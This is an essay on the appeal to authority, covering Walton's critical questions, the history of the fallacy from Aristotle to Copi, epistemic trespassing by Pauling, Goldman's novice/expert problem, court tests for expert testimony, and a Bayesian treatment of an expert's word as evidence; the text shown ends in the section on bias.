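# Appeal to Authority: When Expert Opinion Is Evidence, and What the Galileo Analogy Shows

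## What an appeal to authority is and why it was called a fallacy

An appeal to authority is an argument that a claim is true, or likely, because a named person or group says so. People make such arguments every day. For example, a woman tells a friend that the rash on her side is shingles, and when the friend asks how she knows, she answers that the doctor said so. Her only evidence is what the doctor told her, and she probably could not explain anything about the virus herself.

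Logic textbooks have long listed this kind of argument as a fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it really is. People who distrust experts also often cite Galileo, whom many learned men of his time opposed. Yet few would say that the woman reasoned badly. Walton and Koszowy (2014), in *Two Kinds of Arguments from Authority in the Ad Verecundiam Fallacy*, describe a recent "revolution" in which scholars of argument largely came to accept the argument from expert opinion as legitimate, though easy to abuse.

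### Evidence short of proof

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton set out the argument with two premises, that a source is an expert in some domain and that the source asserts a claim within that domain. The conclusion is that the claim is true. An expert here is someone who has far more true beliefs about a domain than most people and the skill to answer new questions in it. The skill matters as much as the beliefs because, for example, each patient a doctor sees is a new case.

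In a deductively valid argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. This argument isn't valid in that sense, because both its premises can be true when its conclusion is false. The doctor can be competent and diagnose shingles, and the laboratory can still find something else. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* (2010), a paper on how laypeople judge experts, quotes an older version of Walton's pattern, which concludes more cautiously that the claim "may plausibly be taken to be true". That conclusion is better because the premises support nothing stronger.

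The woman has given her friend a defeasible argument, which supports its conclusion unless further information undercuts it. A valid deduction, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises are added. If the friend learns that the doctor made the diagnosis over the telephone, or that a colleague who examined the rash disagreed, the woman's argument supports its conclusion less strongly, even though everything she said remains true. Walton described a burden that shifts between speaker and listener in such exchanges. When the listener asks a pertinent question (he proposed six, about such things as the expert's field, honesty and evidence), the argument lapses until someone answers it. After a good answer, the listener has to ask another question or accept the conclusion.

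Authorities can be wrong, so a doctor's word does not prove a claim. This common objection is much weaker against someone who offers the doctor's word as evidence, meaning a reason that makes the claim more likely. Nearly everything people believe about their own health, or about what happened before they were born, rests on evidence of this kind.

### Being believed and being obeyed

The word "authority" can mean epistemic authority, which is the standing to be believed, or practical authority, which is the standing to be obeyed. Goodwin (1997) notes in *Forms of Authority and the Real Argumentum ad Verecundiam* that English marks the difference with a preposition: an expert is *an* authority, while a commander is *in* authority. Other writers call practical authority "administrative" or "deontic" but draw much the same contrast.

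One person can hold both kinds of authority. Walton and Koszowy use the case of a doctor who advises an elderly patient on medication, then decides that she is no longer fit to drive and revokes her licence. The advice carries weight because of what the doctor knows, but the revocation takes effect because of the doctor's position as a licensed physician, whether or not the patient finds the reasoning persuasive. Their other example is a wedding. When an authorised official pronounces a couple married, the pronouncement itself makes them married (unless, say, one of them already had a spouse), whereas a doctor's diagnosis does not give the patient the disease.

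Richard Whately, the nineteenth-century English logician and churchman, had already made this distinction in his *Elements of Logic*, in a passage that Hansen (2006) recovers in *Whately on Arguments Involving Authority*. Whately called the claim to deference *auctoritas* and the claim to obedience *potestas*, and he saw that only the first comes in degrees. A witness or scholar may deserve anything from complete trust to the faintest presumption, whereas a magistrate either has the right to give a certain order or lacks it. This is a good reason to keep the two apart, since treating an expert like a magistrate leaves no room for partial trust, which most expert opinion deserves.

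Epistemic and practical authority differ in the ground on which someone expects the listener to go along. Goodwin shows that the grammatical difference between statements and orders doesn't reliably separate them. A car mechanic who says "twist this" is using an imperative, but the owner twists because the mechanic understands engines. The Catholic Church, meanwhile, claims the power to require belief in certain doctrines, which looks like a command even though its object is a statement.

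Citing an expert is also different from using one to silence an opponent. Suppose the friend persists, saying the rash looks just like the one her sister got from a new detergent. The woman might reply that the doctor considered an allergy and ruled it out, which adds to the evidence. Or she might ask, "Who are you to argue with a doctor?" That reply adds nothing to the case for shingles and only makes it awkward to go on. The Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst treat fallacies as breaches of the rules of a reasonable discussion. On their account, people misuse authority when they cite it to escape the duty of defending a claim, as the woman does in her second reply. *Expert Authority And Ad Verecundiam Arguments* points out that even reasonable discussants often have no choice but to rely on experts, so not every appeal to authority is an abuse of this kind.

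### How the label arose

Aristotle was fairly friendly to authority. In *Topics*, his handbook on debate, he wrote that a demonstration starts from premises that are true and primary, which are convincing on their own. Dialectical reasoning, which people use in discussion, starts from reputable opinions, meaning those accepted by everyone, by most people, or by all, most or the most distinguished of the philosophers. He also noted that people will agree with the doctor about medicine and with the geometer about geometry. The opinion of the wise could therefore serve as a starting point for discussion, but it could not replace a demonstration. None of the thirteen fallacies in his *Sophistical Refutations* is an appeal to authority.

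In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas considered the objection that theology would be using the weakest form of proof if it argued from authority. He discussed it in *Whether sacred doctrine is a matter of argument*, an article of his *Summa Theologiae*. In another translation of the article, the objector credits the phrase to Boethius, the late Roman philosopher. Aquinas replied that an argument from authority is the weakest when it rests on human reason but the strongest when it rests on divine revelation. People who quote only the first half make it sound as if he dismissed arguments from human authority, when he was ranking them. In the same reply he allowed theologians to cite philosophers as "extrinsic and probable arguments", which is close to what a modern writer means by defeasible evidence. He also thought that inquiry requires trust. Peters (2024), in *Thomas Aquinas on Non-Theological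 Faith*, points to his view that one science often takes its starting principles on the word of another, as optics does from geometry.

The French theologians Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole added the appeal to authority to the list of fallacies in 1662, in the *Port-Royal Logic*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they described a "sophism of authority" in which people believe a speaker because of some quality that has no bearing on the question. Their examples were age and experience (in matters that depend on neither) and noble birth. They also warned against treating a graceful manner as a sign of truth. They did not object to believing a competent person on matters within that person's competence.

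John Locke gave the appeal to authority its Latin name, *argumentum ad verecundiam*, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690, book IV, chapter 17). He listed it first among four sorts of argument that people use to win assent, or at least to awe an opponent into silence. *Verecundia* means modesty or a sense of shame. In Locke's account, some men have made a name through "parts [talents], learning, eminency, power, or some other cause", and others think it immodest to question them. Whoever can cite such a man therefore expects to win the argument, and is ready to call anyone who still objects impudent.

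Locke's passage describes the argument almost entirely in terms of manners, such as dignity, pride, respect, submission and insolence. He never called it a fallacy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it unlikely that he wanted people never to rely on superior knowledge. He objected to using shame to make people agree. A person who is too embarrassed to contradict a great man has learned nothing about whether the man is right, just as if the embarrassment came from the man's wealth.

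Goodwin takes this reading furthest. She proposes sorting kinds of authority by what people call someone who doesn't follow them. A soldier who refuses to charge is disobedient, and a patient who doesn't take prescribed pills is imprudent. Locke's objector is impudent, and the penalty is public shame, so Goodwin concludes that Locke had in mind a separate authority of dignity, which can't be reduced to command or expertise. Her model is the Roman Senate in Cicero's time, which could not pass laws and had no executive power. Its advisory opinions still made it the strongest body in the state, because Romans thought it shameless to defy them. Cicero used that vocabulary against Mark Antony, who did defy them. Goodwin finds a modern remnant of this authority in clients who respond to a lawyer's or doctor's expertise as if it were rank. Ashamed to object in person, they seem to agree and then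 do something else.

Walton and Koszowy read Locke more broadly. They think he was describing a general social mechanism that covers both experts and officials, since he names learning alongside eminency and power. The text partly supports them, because it includes a "learned doctor" among the people whom it is considered insolent to contradict. Goodwin therefore separates dignity from expertise more sharply than Locke did. Locke also distrusted borrowed opinion, holding that only the fourth sort of argument, *ad judicium*, which draws on the foundations of knowledge and probability, advances anyone toward knowledge. But on either reading he objected to the pressure to yield, and did not address how well doctors diagnose or how far patients should trust them.

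Later authors turned Locke's phrase into the name of a fallacy and mostly dropped the idea of shame from it. Jeremy Bentham's view, in his 1824 work on the tricks of parliamentary debate, was still close to Locke's. He set four conditions for a reliable appeal to authority and complained of debaters who cited authority when they could have given relevant arguments. Whately held that the arguments on Locke's list were fallacies only when someone used them unfairly. In the 1961 edition of his influential textbook *Introduction to Logic*, the American logician Irving Copi listed *ad verecundiam* among eighteen informal fallacies. In a later edition, which Goodwin quotes, he granted that citing an authority within the authority's own field is often perfectly legitimate, and he kept the name of the fallacy for citations outside it. The stock example is a celebrity endorsing a product. Although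 this error has Locke's name for it, it is much closer to the one Arnauld and Nicole described than to the one Locke described.

In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin called the typical textbook chapter on fallacies "as debased, worn-out and dogmatic a treatment as could be imagined", bound by tradition and short on both logic and history. He reported that writers nearly always defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not, though later scholars think he overstated how common that definition was. Applied strictly, the definition works poorly for appeals to authority. The woman's argument about her rash is not deductively valid, so she would commit a fallacy whenever her friend found it convincing, and so would anyone who took an umbrella because of a weather forecast. In much of the later work on authority, Walton and others try to explain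 what goes wrong in the bad cases without condemning the ordinary ones.

### From "knows" to "must be obeyed"

Walton and Koszowy attribute much of the trouble to confusion between the two kinds of authority. Listeners normally feel free to question a claim, but much less free to question an order from someone entitled to give it. A listener who treats an expert's claim as such an order will think questions are out of place and keep quiet, so an argument that deserved some weight gets far too much. The speaker can encourage this mistake by hinting that the listener has no right to ask. The mistake is easy to make in medicine because a doctor has both knowledge and some power to tell patients what to do, and a worried patient may struggle to remember the advice, let alone examine it.

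People can also mistake a right to give orders for knowledge. The head of a laboratory may have the right to decide who uses which bench, but if a technician accepts her view that a sample is contaminated because she is the boss, he has treated her power to direct work as knowledge of chemistry. Hansen adds that this is a mistake even when the boss is also an expert, because the technician has believed her for the wrong reason. Józef Bocheński, the Polish logician from whom Walton and Koszowy take part of their scheme, warned against the opposite mistake of treating knowledge as a right to command. A doctor may know exactly what another year of drinking will do to a patient's liver, but that doesn't mean the patient has to obey her.

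This explanation fits Locke's scene well, and it accounts for a case the textbook definition misses, in which an appeal to a real expert speaking within her own field is still a bad argument. It doesn't fit celebrity endorsements well, because nobody feels bound to obey a film star. Walton and Koszowy present the idea as a hypothesis, leave testing it on actual cases to later research, and suggest at the end that undue deference may lie behind bad appeals to both kinds of authority. That broader diagnosis is probably safer but less informative, since calling deference "undue" presupposes some way of telling how much is due. Goodwin resists using Locke's name for every misuse of expertise, because expertise can be misused in many ways that have nothing to do with shame.

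The doctor's word, then, is not proof, but a patient would usually be foolish to ignore it. What makes some appeals to authority good and others bad?

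## How to test an appeal to an expert

Walton wrote out the premises of the argument, so that a listener can see which one is missing or false, and then supplied questions for testing the rest. In *On a Razor's Edge*, Walton (2014) explains that his first version, from 1989, had a third premise, that the claim lies within the expert's domain, which a later version folds into the first. The older version is easier to use because a separate premise about the domain makes it obvious when someone has left the domain out, as in "a Nobel laureate believes it."

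Many everyday appeals to experts fail because they don't identify the experts. "Experts say that this diet is dangerous" names no person or institution, so the listener can't find out whether the experts are honest or well informed. Walton counts the missing source among the most common faults in political argument and newsmagazines.

To link the other premises to the conclusion, Walton sometimes adds the premise that if an expert in a domain asserts a claim within it, the claim is true. He treats this rule as defeasible, like the rule that an object that looks red is red. That example comes from the American philosopher John Pollock, who imagined an observer learning that a red lamp is shining on the object. This fact removes the observer's reason for thinking the object is red, but doesn't show that it is some other colour. Pollock called such a fact an undercutter, and a fact that shows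 the claim itself to be false a rebutter.

People who attack experts often confuse discrediting an expert with disproving her claim. If it turns out that a doctor was drunk when she diagnosed shingles, her diagnosis is very weak evidence, but the patient may still have shingles.

### The six questions

Walton's critical questions mostly search for undercutters. In plain words they are:

- Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert?
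- Field: is the source an expert in the field to which the claim belongs?
- Opinion: what did the source actually say, and does it imply the claim?
- Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable?
- Consistency: does the claim fit with what other experts say?
- Backup evidence: does the source have evidence for it?

Franz Gall, the phrenologist, fails the expertise question. He had followers who believed he could read people's characters from the shapes of their skulls, but Grundmann, in *Experts*, holds that he was never an expert, because nobody can competently judge personality that way. An employer who chose clerks on a phrenologist's advice would have mistaken reputation for knowledge. Grundmann does count the ancient astronomer Ptolemy as an expert in his own time, even though Ptolemy placed the Earth at the centre of the universe.

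A statue in California illustrates both the opinion question and the backup evidence question. In 1985 the J. Paul Getty Museum paid seven million dollars for a kouros, a marble figure of a standing youth of a type Greek sculptors made in the sixth century BC. Norman Herz, a geologist, concluded with 90% probability that the marble came from the Greek island of Thasos. A dealer who reported this as "a geologist has confirmed that the statue is ancient" would fail the opinion question by overstating Herz's conclusion. Herz's finding was about where the stone came from, and a modern forger could also carve marble from Thasos.

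A second geologist, Stanley Margolis, did address the statue's age. He argued that magnesium had leached out of its surface over many centuries, so it could not be a forgery. This was a good answer to the backup evidence question until a marine chemist, Miriam Kastner, produced the same kind of change in a laboratory. Anyone who still quoted Margolis's conclusion after that was relying on a claim his evidence no longer supported. Kastner's result is an undercutter, because it shows only that a forger could have aged the stone. A letter about the statue's earlier ownership was more damaging, because it was dated 1952 but carried a postcode that did not exist until 1972. Walton reports that the museum's label read "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

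The trustworthiness question covers bias, honesty and care. A surveyor who reports that a house has no damp may be fully qualified and working in his own field, but if the seller is his brother, a buyer who relies on the report is assuming that the surveyor's competence guarantees his honesty.

The virologist Peter Duesberg is a useful case for the consistency question because he passes the two most obvious tests. He was famous in his field, and when he denied that a virus causes AIDS, he was speaking about viruses. Nearly all the other relevant experts disagreed with him. A person who cites Duesberg and leaves out the rest has picked the exception and presented it as the voice of the field. (How much the agreement of the others adds depends on how independently they reached it.)

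A question doesn't always shift the burden to the speaker. In 2001 Chris Reed, a researcher on computer models of argument, asked Walton whether the critical questions could appear as statements on an argument diagram. Walton couldn't see how, because some questions defeat an argument just by being asked, while others have no effect until the questioner backs them up. He and Thomas Gordon later built this difference into Carneades, a computer system for modelling arguments. In Carneades, a listener who asks for the expert's evidence obliges the speaker to provide it, and the argument fails if the speaker doesn't. A listener who suggests that the expert is dishonest, or that other experts disagree, has to give some evidence first.

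This rule seems right for dishonesty. Otherwise anyone could defeat any appeal to an expert just by asking whether she is honest. The rule is more doubtful for disagreement among experts. Someone who cites Duesberg can probably find out what other virologists think at least as easily as the listener can, yet the rule lets him keep quiet about any disagreement until the listener discovers it.

Walton concludes that it is generally a mistake to trust experts, though people often have to rely on them. He recommends accepting what they say provisionally while continuing to ask questions. He also thinks that asking these questions addresses the objection of the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, who calls the appeal to expert opinion weak in general and treats it as a bare step from "an expert says so" to "it is so". For Walton, the fallacy is to take that step while ignoring the questions or shielding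 the expert from them.

### Linus Pauling and the edge of a field

The field question is the easiest of the six when a film star is selling medicine, but it is much harder with Linus Pauling. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 for explaining chemical bonds, and the Peace Prize for 1962 for his campaign against nuclear weapons tests. In his 1970 book *Vitamin C and the Common Cold*, he told the public that large doses of the vitamin help against colds. He and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron later reported that patients with advanced cancer who received large doses of vitamin C lived longer than earlier patients who had not.

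Pauling offered evidence, but it was poor. For colds, he pooled the results of four studies in one of the first published meta-analyses, but *Linus Pauling: Maverick or Messiah?* (1999) describes all four as exceedingly bad. The cancer reports looked back over past cases without proper controls or blinding, and some patients may already have been short of vitamin C, as *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials* points out. The Mayo Clinic then ran two randomised trials in which cancer patients swallowed either 10 grams of vitamin C or a placebo, and neither trial found a significant difference.

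Pauling didn't accept this. He and Charles Moertel, who directed medical oncology at the Mayo Clinic, quarrelled in public, and according to *The Result of Vitamin C Treatment of Patients with Cancer* each side accused the other of misconduct and incompetence. In 1986 the two men set out their cases side by side in *A proposition*. Pauling still maintained that vitamin C, added to ordinary treatment, improved the general health of almost all cancer patients and greatly helped some of them.

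One test is whether the expert is speaking within his field. Vitamin C is a molecule, and few people have ever understood molecules better than Pauling, but finding out whether it keeps cancer patients alive takes skill in comparing groups of patients fairly. Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) defines a field by a set of questions, which may be far narrower than a university department, and an expert in it as someone who has enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Its leading example of an epistemic trespasser, an expert in one field who passes judgement in another where he lacks the evidence or the skill, is Pauling.

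Ballantyne adds that many questions, which he calls hybridized, belong to several fields at once. To explain the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for instance, researchers need palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A specialist who answers such a question with the tools of one field trespasses on the others, even though the boundaries between them are not obvious. Ballantyne therefore thinks trespassing is common among ordinary researchers as well as celebrities.

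The vitamin C question was also hybridized, and doctors did not have all the answers. Researchers later confirmed that vitamin C reaches much higher levels in the blood when given by vein than by mouth. Cameron and Pauling had used both routes, while the Mayo trials used only tablets. *Bias against Vitamin C in Mainstream Medicine* also argues that doctors judged the vitamin unfairly, and reports that the US National Institutes of Health rejected all of Cameron and Pauling's applications to fund randomised trials. These points deserve some weight because they explain why Pauling's evidence was no better and leave open what vitamin C might do when given by vein. But they don't show that the treatment worked, and Cameron gave it mainly by mouth.

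Ballantyne separates investigating a question in someone else's field, which may be perfectly proper, from holding a confident opinion about it. This distinction fits Pauling well. His knowledge of chemistry was a good reason for doctors to test his idea, but a much weaker reason for patients to believe it. The error of a patient who took the tablets because a double Nobel laureate recommended them was to carry authority from one field into another. (The trustworthiness question would have been worth asking as well, since Ballantyne reports that vitamin manufacturers paid for Pauling's campaign.)

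Outsiders to a field are sometimes right. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised, but that they still need a refined sense of whom to defer to and how far. Pauling seems to have lacked this, since he responded to the unfavourable trials by alleging fraud and careless science.

### What an outsider can check

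A patient must know something about clinical trials herself to judge whether Pauling knew how to run one. In another work called *Experts*, the American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered the hardest form of this problem, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice without the time or ability to become an expert must decide which to believe. He asked whether she can ever have good reasons for her choice.

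Goldman defines an expert as someone with true beliefs and the skill to answer new questions. Doing better than other people isn't enough, because where almost everyone has many false beliefs, a person who avoids two or three of them is still no expert. Goldman therefore also requires a substantial body of true beliefs, though he admits that the threshold is vague. Being an expert in this sense is different from having a reputation as one.

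Two scholars with opposite views on the main questions of a domain can't both be experts under this definition, because one of them must be largely wrong. Goldman accepts this, and allows a weaker sense of the word for someone who knows the evidence and the literature thoroughly but has drawn the wrong conclusions. Ballantyne's definition, based on evidence and skill, lets Isaac Newton count as an expert on the physics of his day even where he was mistaken. It is also easier for a novice to apply, because she can look for signs that a person has studied the evidence without already knowing the answer to the disputed question.

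Grundmann has another objection to defining experts by their true beliefs. He imagines Max, who can't do advanced mathematics but has a close friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers all his questions. Max can produce any number of true mathematical beliefs, yet no one would call him a mathematician. Goldman requires experts to have skill, but Max can meet that requirement because Goldman lets experts use outside apparatus and data-banks, and Andrew serves as Max's data-bank. Grundmann therefore requires experts to reason from the evidence themselves.

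Goldman explains what a novice can check by dividing the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric and exoteric ones. An esoteric statement belongs to the expert's domain, and the novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement lies outside the domain, and she may be able to check it. When a pathologist testifies that the cells on a slide are malignant, his statement is esoteric to the jurors. When he adds that he examined the slide on a Tuesday, they can check the laboratory's records. Most of the important steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, as are claims about how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion.

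Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still help: the arguments the two experts exchange, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice who can't follow two experts' arguments can still compare the experts by watching how they respond to each other. One expert may have a reply whenever the other offers evidence, while the other never answers those replies. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority, and says he doesn't mean skill in debate. The novice can't tell whether the replies are correct, but she infers that the expert who gives them knows more, since that would best explain the pattern, and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman mentions quickness and smoothness as further signs, but warns that well-coached witnesses have both.

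An audience can find the less qualified of two experts more convincing. In January 2019 the German talk show *Anne Will* had two professors debate whether nitrogen oxides from diesel cars were harmful at levels near the legal limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist who directed a hospital, argued that they were not. He had written that smokers inhale a concentration up to a million times higher and would die within months if the official view were right. The epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann answered awkwardly, with numbers and references to countless studies. Grundmann reports that the audience was baffled and that Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. Yet Köhler had never done any research on these gases, while Wichmann did, and the great majority of the relevant scientists agreed with Wichmann.

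Goldman could fairly answer that Köhler won on signs that Goldman himself had called unreliable. But Goldman's main sign, that one expert has left a point unanswered, is hardly more reliable in practice. To use it, a viewer must be able to tell an answer from a change of subject, and in a technical dispute she often can't. Grundmann gives dialectical performance almost no weight, and for public debates he is probably right.

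Credentials are much easier to check. Goldman regards a degree or a licence as a record of other experts' judgement that the holder has learned the methods and basic facts of a field. Credentials therefore help identify people with no training, but they are much less useful when both sides have them. Köhler and Wichmann, for example, both had the title of professor. Credentials also record past competence, which may not last, and cover a whole discipline, while the question may be narrow.

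To show that interests matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap alone doesn't prove that the company analyses were wrong, since companies may choose to study their most promising drugs. But because company analyses so rarely reach unfavourable conclusions, a reader learns little when one doesn't. If everyone in a discipline gains from exaggerating its results, the bias is harder to spot, because comparing one member with another won't reveal it.

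Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can sometimes check one without knowing the field, because a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (novices can judge it too) at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, when he was writing, an ordinary person could only guess whether it was true, but on the day itself anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to see. If an astronomer's predictions like this repeatedly come true, a novice can conclude that the astronomer has some way of knowing that she lacks, even if she has no idea what it is.

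Repairs work the same way. A driver who can't diagnose her car can still see that it runs after the mechanic has fixed it. Luck is a poor explanation in both cases because there are so many wrong answers. A person who guesses the date of an eclipse will almost always miss. Goldman adds that proven experts can vouch for others by training them or assessing their work, so a few direct checks may support trust in many more people.

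Such checks aren't always possible. Jurors can't investigate the past testimony of two rival witnesses. Grundmann notes that historians, philosophers and mathematicians seldom make predictions that the public can check, and that scientists test many of theirs in laboratories where laypeople couldn't understand the result. Short records can also mislead. Huang, in *Track Records*, built a computer model in which simulated scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once a round and can see exactly how well the others have predicted the tosses so far. In one version they learn only from their own tosses, while in the other they also move toward the opinions of those with the best records.

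The simulated scientists who listened to the best predictors ended up less accurate on average. Some had good early records by luck, and the rest moved toward their opinions. Opinions then became so similar that no one could tell from the records who was better. When Huang made everyone wait for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, accuracy improved greatly. The model covers scientists judging one another, not laypeople judging scientists, and tossing coins is much simpler than real research. Still, it suggests caution about short records when predictions are often right by chance, as they are with coin tosses. A few eclipses predicted to the day are already impressive, because such predictions are rarely right by luck.

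### The objection that only an expert could apply the tests

Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University and Oxford, thinks that Goldman's project can't succeed (*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, *Erkenntnis*, 2024). He accepts that the five kinds of evidence are good signs of expertise and that people use them. But he denies that they can show a novice which side to trust when she has no idea, or correct her when she already trusts the wrong people.

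His main example is the dispute over climate change. Those who deny that humans are warming the planet have fluent speakers with a reply to everything. They also have credentialed allies, who have included Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They attribute the agreement among climate scientists to groupthink, and they respond to complaints about industry money by saying that climate scientists depend on grants. They also dispute the temperature record, and with it the scientists' track record.

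Levy thinks these replies are bad, but that it takes expertise to see why. To answer the charge of groupthink, for example, a novice would have to know how much scientists ought to rely on one another. All scientists do so to some extent. A biologist with no special knowledge of evolutionary theory accepts it partly on trust, and is right to. How much scientists should rely on one another varies by specialism, and only insiders know the right amount. Even track records can be harder for a novice to judge than they look. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

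A novice who rules on such matters is judging outside their expertise, as Pauling did, but with less preparation. Levy argues that if experts are unreliable outside their own fields, people with no relevant expertise can hardly be better, so the novice's verdict is suspect for the same reason.

Levy says that people use credentials, consensus and similar cues to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts well-known universities will trust a professor from one of them, and will distrust a speaker funded by a source she thinks corrupt. In his view, Fox News viewers and *New York Times* readers both respond rationally to the cues they get, such as a caption naming an expert's institution, but they reach different conclusions because they began by trusting different institutions. A reminder to check credentials or funding can still help a person who already trusts reliable sources. For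 others, Levy's advice is to "trust well", which he concedes may not be very useful.

The objection is strong against anyone who hopes that a checklist will settle a long public dispute, especially when somebody is paying to keep it going. It is weaker against the eclipse example, because anyone who sees the sky darken on the predicted day can confirm the prediction without first trusting a university. Levy grants that some records are this easy to check, but replies that disputes about such matters don't last, so the test is useful mainly where nobody needs it. That seems true, but it still gives Goldman part of what he wanted, a case in which a novice's trust rests on something she has seen for herself. It is less clear how far that trust can properly extend, since accurate eclipse dates are excellent evidence that astronomers are reliable but very little evidence that nutritionists are.

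The German television audience falls somewhere between these cases. Grundmann says that a quick look at Wikipedia would have shown viewers which of the two professors worked on nitrogen oxides. Viewers who checked would have been extending their trust to Wikipedia and the scientific institutions behind the facts it reports, as Levy describes. Grundmann more or less agrees, since his method starts from trust in science as an institution. He adds that people should withdraw this trust if they learn that science has stopped working properly. Many viewers presumably trusted science already and didn't think to use that trust. Walton's questions can likewise remind someone who trusts medical research that a chemist is not an oncologist, but they won't persuade someone who thinks all medical research is corrupt.

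Levy would rather improve the conditions in which people decide whom to trust. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, laws and trade associations began to help keep sellers honest, and he wants something similar for claims to knowledge.

### How American courts screen experts

A juror who hears two opposed expert witnesses is in the same position as Goldman's novice, so American judges have long decided which expert testimony the jury may hear. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court held that the scientific principle behind the testimony must have "gained general acceptance" in its field. Goldman describes this as the governing test until 1993, when the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. Under *Daubert*, judges weigh four criteria, none of which is necessary or sufficient: whether the method has been tested, how often it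 goes wrong, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, and whether it is generally accepted.

Both tests spare jurors some of the work, but a judge is usually a novice too. Under *Frye* she defers to the experts, so the result depends on which experts count as the field, and phrenology, for example, was generally accepted among phrenologists. *Daubert* gives her more evidence to use, because error rates and tests resemble Goldman's track records, though she may need help to understand them.

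Trespassing may be easier for a court to catch. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges, lawyers and jurors can often recognise it from a witness's credentials and track record, and that judges should not let recognisable trespassers testify as experts. Levy is less hopeful, because deciding where one field ends and another begins can itself take expertise. Climate science draws on physics, for example, so a physicist who testifies about the climate may or may not be trespassing. Other cases are clearer, and the article holds that a disclaimer doesn't excuse them. A toxicologist who gives the jury her opinion of the statistics is trespassing even if she first tells them that she is no statistician.

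## How much an expert's word should change a belief

A doctor can pass all six of Walton's questions and still be wrong about a rash. The questions help a listener reject bad appeals to experts, but they don't help her decide whether a good one should leave her slightly more confident or nearly certain. To decide that, she can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, and treat the doctor's statement as evidence, much like a blood test. She needs to know how often the doctor would make that statement if it were true, and how often if it were false.

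### The arithmetic of a diagnosis

Suppose a doctor diagnoses shingles in 90% of patients who have it and in 20% of patients who have some other rash. Her diagnosis is then 4.5 times as likely (90 divided by 20) if the patient has shingles as if he has another rash. This number is called the likelihood ratio of her diagnosis.

The rule is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, since one such patient has shingles for every nine who don't. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

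odds after the diagnosis = odds before the diagnosis × likelihood ratio

If 10% of patients with this sort of rash have shingles, odds of 1 to 9 become 4.5 to 9, or 1 to 2, and the probability rises from 10% to about 33%. If half of them have shingles, odds of 1 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to about 82%. The starting probability is called the prior, and a sensible one usually begins with the base rate, which is how common something is in the whole group.

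Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 patients at the 10% base rate, 100 have shingles, and the doctor diagnoses it in 90 of them. She also diagnoses it in 180 of the other 900. Only 90 of her 270 diagnoses, or one third, are right.

Suppose a doctor is called "90% reliable" because she diagnoses shingles in 90% of the patients who have it. Someone who hears this may wrongly conclude that a patient she diagnoses with shingles has a 90% chance of having it. That chance also depends on how often she diagnoses shingles in patients who don't have it, and on how common shingles is among the patients she sees. A doctor who diagnosed shingles in everyone would catch every case, but her diagnosis would be no evidence that a patient had shingles.

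The shortcut of treating an expert's accuracy as the probability that a claim is true works in one special case. Hornikx, Harris and Boekema (2017), in *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed to counter an expert opinion?*, told participants how often an expert was right, for example in 80% of similar cases. They assumed a prior of 50% and an expert who is equally accurate about true and false claims. Under those assumptions, a claim the expert affirms is 80% likely to be true. But if the prior is 10%, even an expert who is right 90% of the time about both true and false claims raises the probability to only 50%.

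"Reliable" can also mean that 90% of the claims an expert affirms turn out to be true. The patient can use that figure to answer his question, but only if his case comes from the same mix as the cases in the doctor's record. A doctor could earn such a record in a clinic where most patients have shingles, then do much worse in a general practice where few have it.

An expert's "no" can change a belief more than her "yes". If the doctor in the example always gives a verdict, she rules out shingles in 10% of the patients who have it and in 80% of those who don't, so her "no" has a likelihood ratio of one eighth. If the probability of shingles starts at 50%, her "yes" raises it to 82% and her "no" lowers it to 11%.

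In practice nobody gives the patient these figures. The rate of false alarms is probably the hardest to find, because a patient who recovers from a rash may never learn that it wasn't shingles. Still, a rough guess is often enough, because whether the ratio is closer to 1, 5 or 100 matters much more than whether it is 4 or 5.

### Bias and testimony against interest

The doctor who diagnoses shingles in everyone has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them. The same is true of a dealer who calls every car on his lot sound. He may know a lot about cars, and this one may well be sound, but he would have said so even if it weren't. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, point out that a ratio below 1 lowers belief, so a listener who thinks someone is a liar should find his claim less likely after hearing it.

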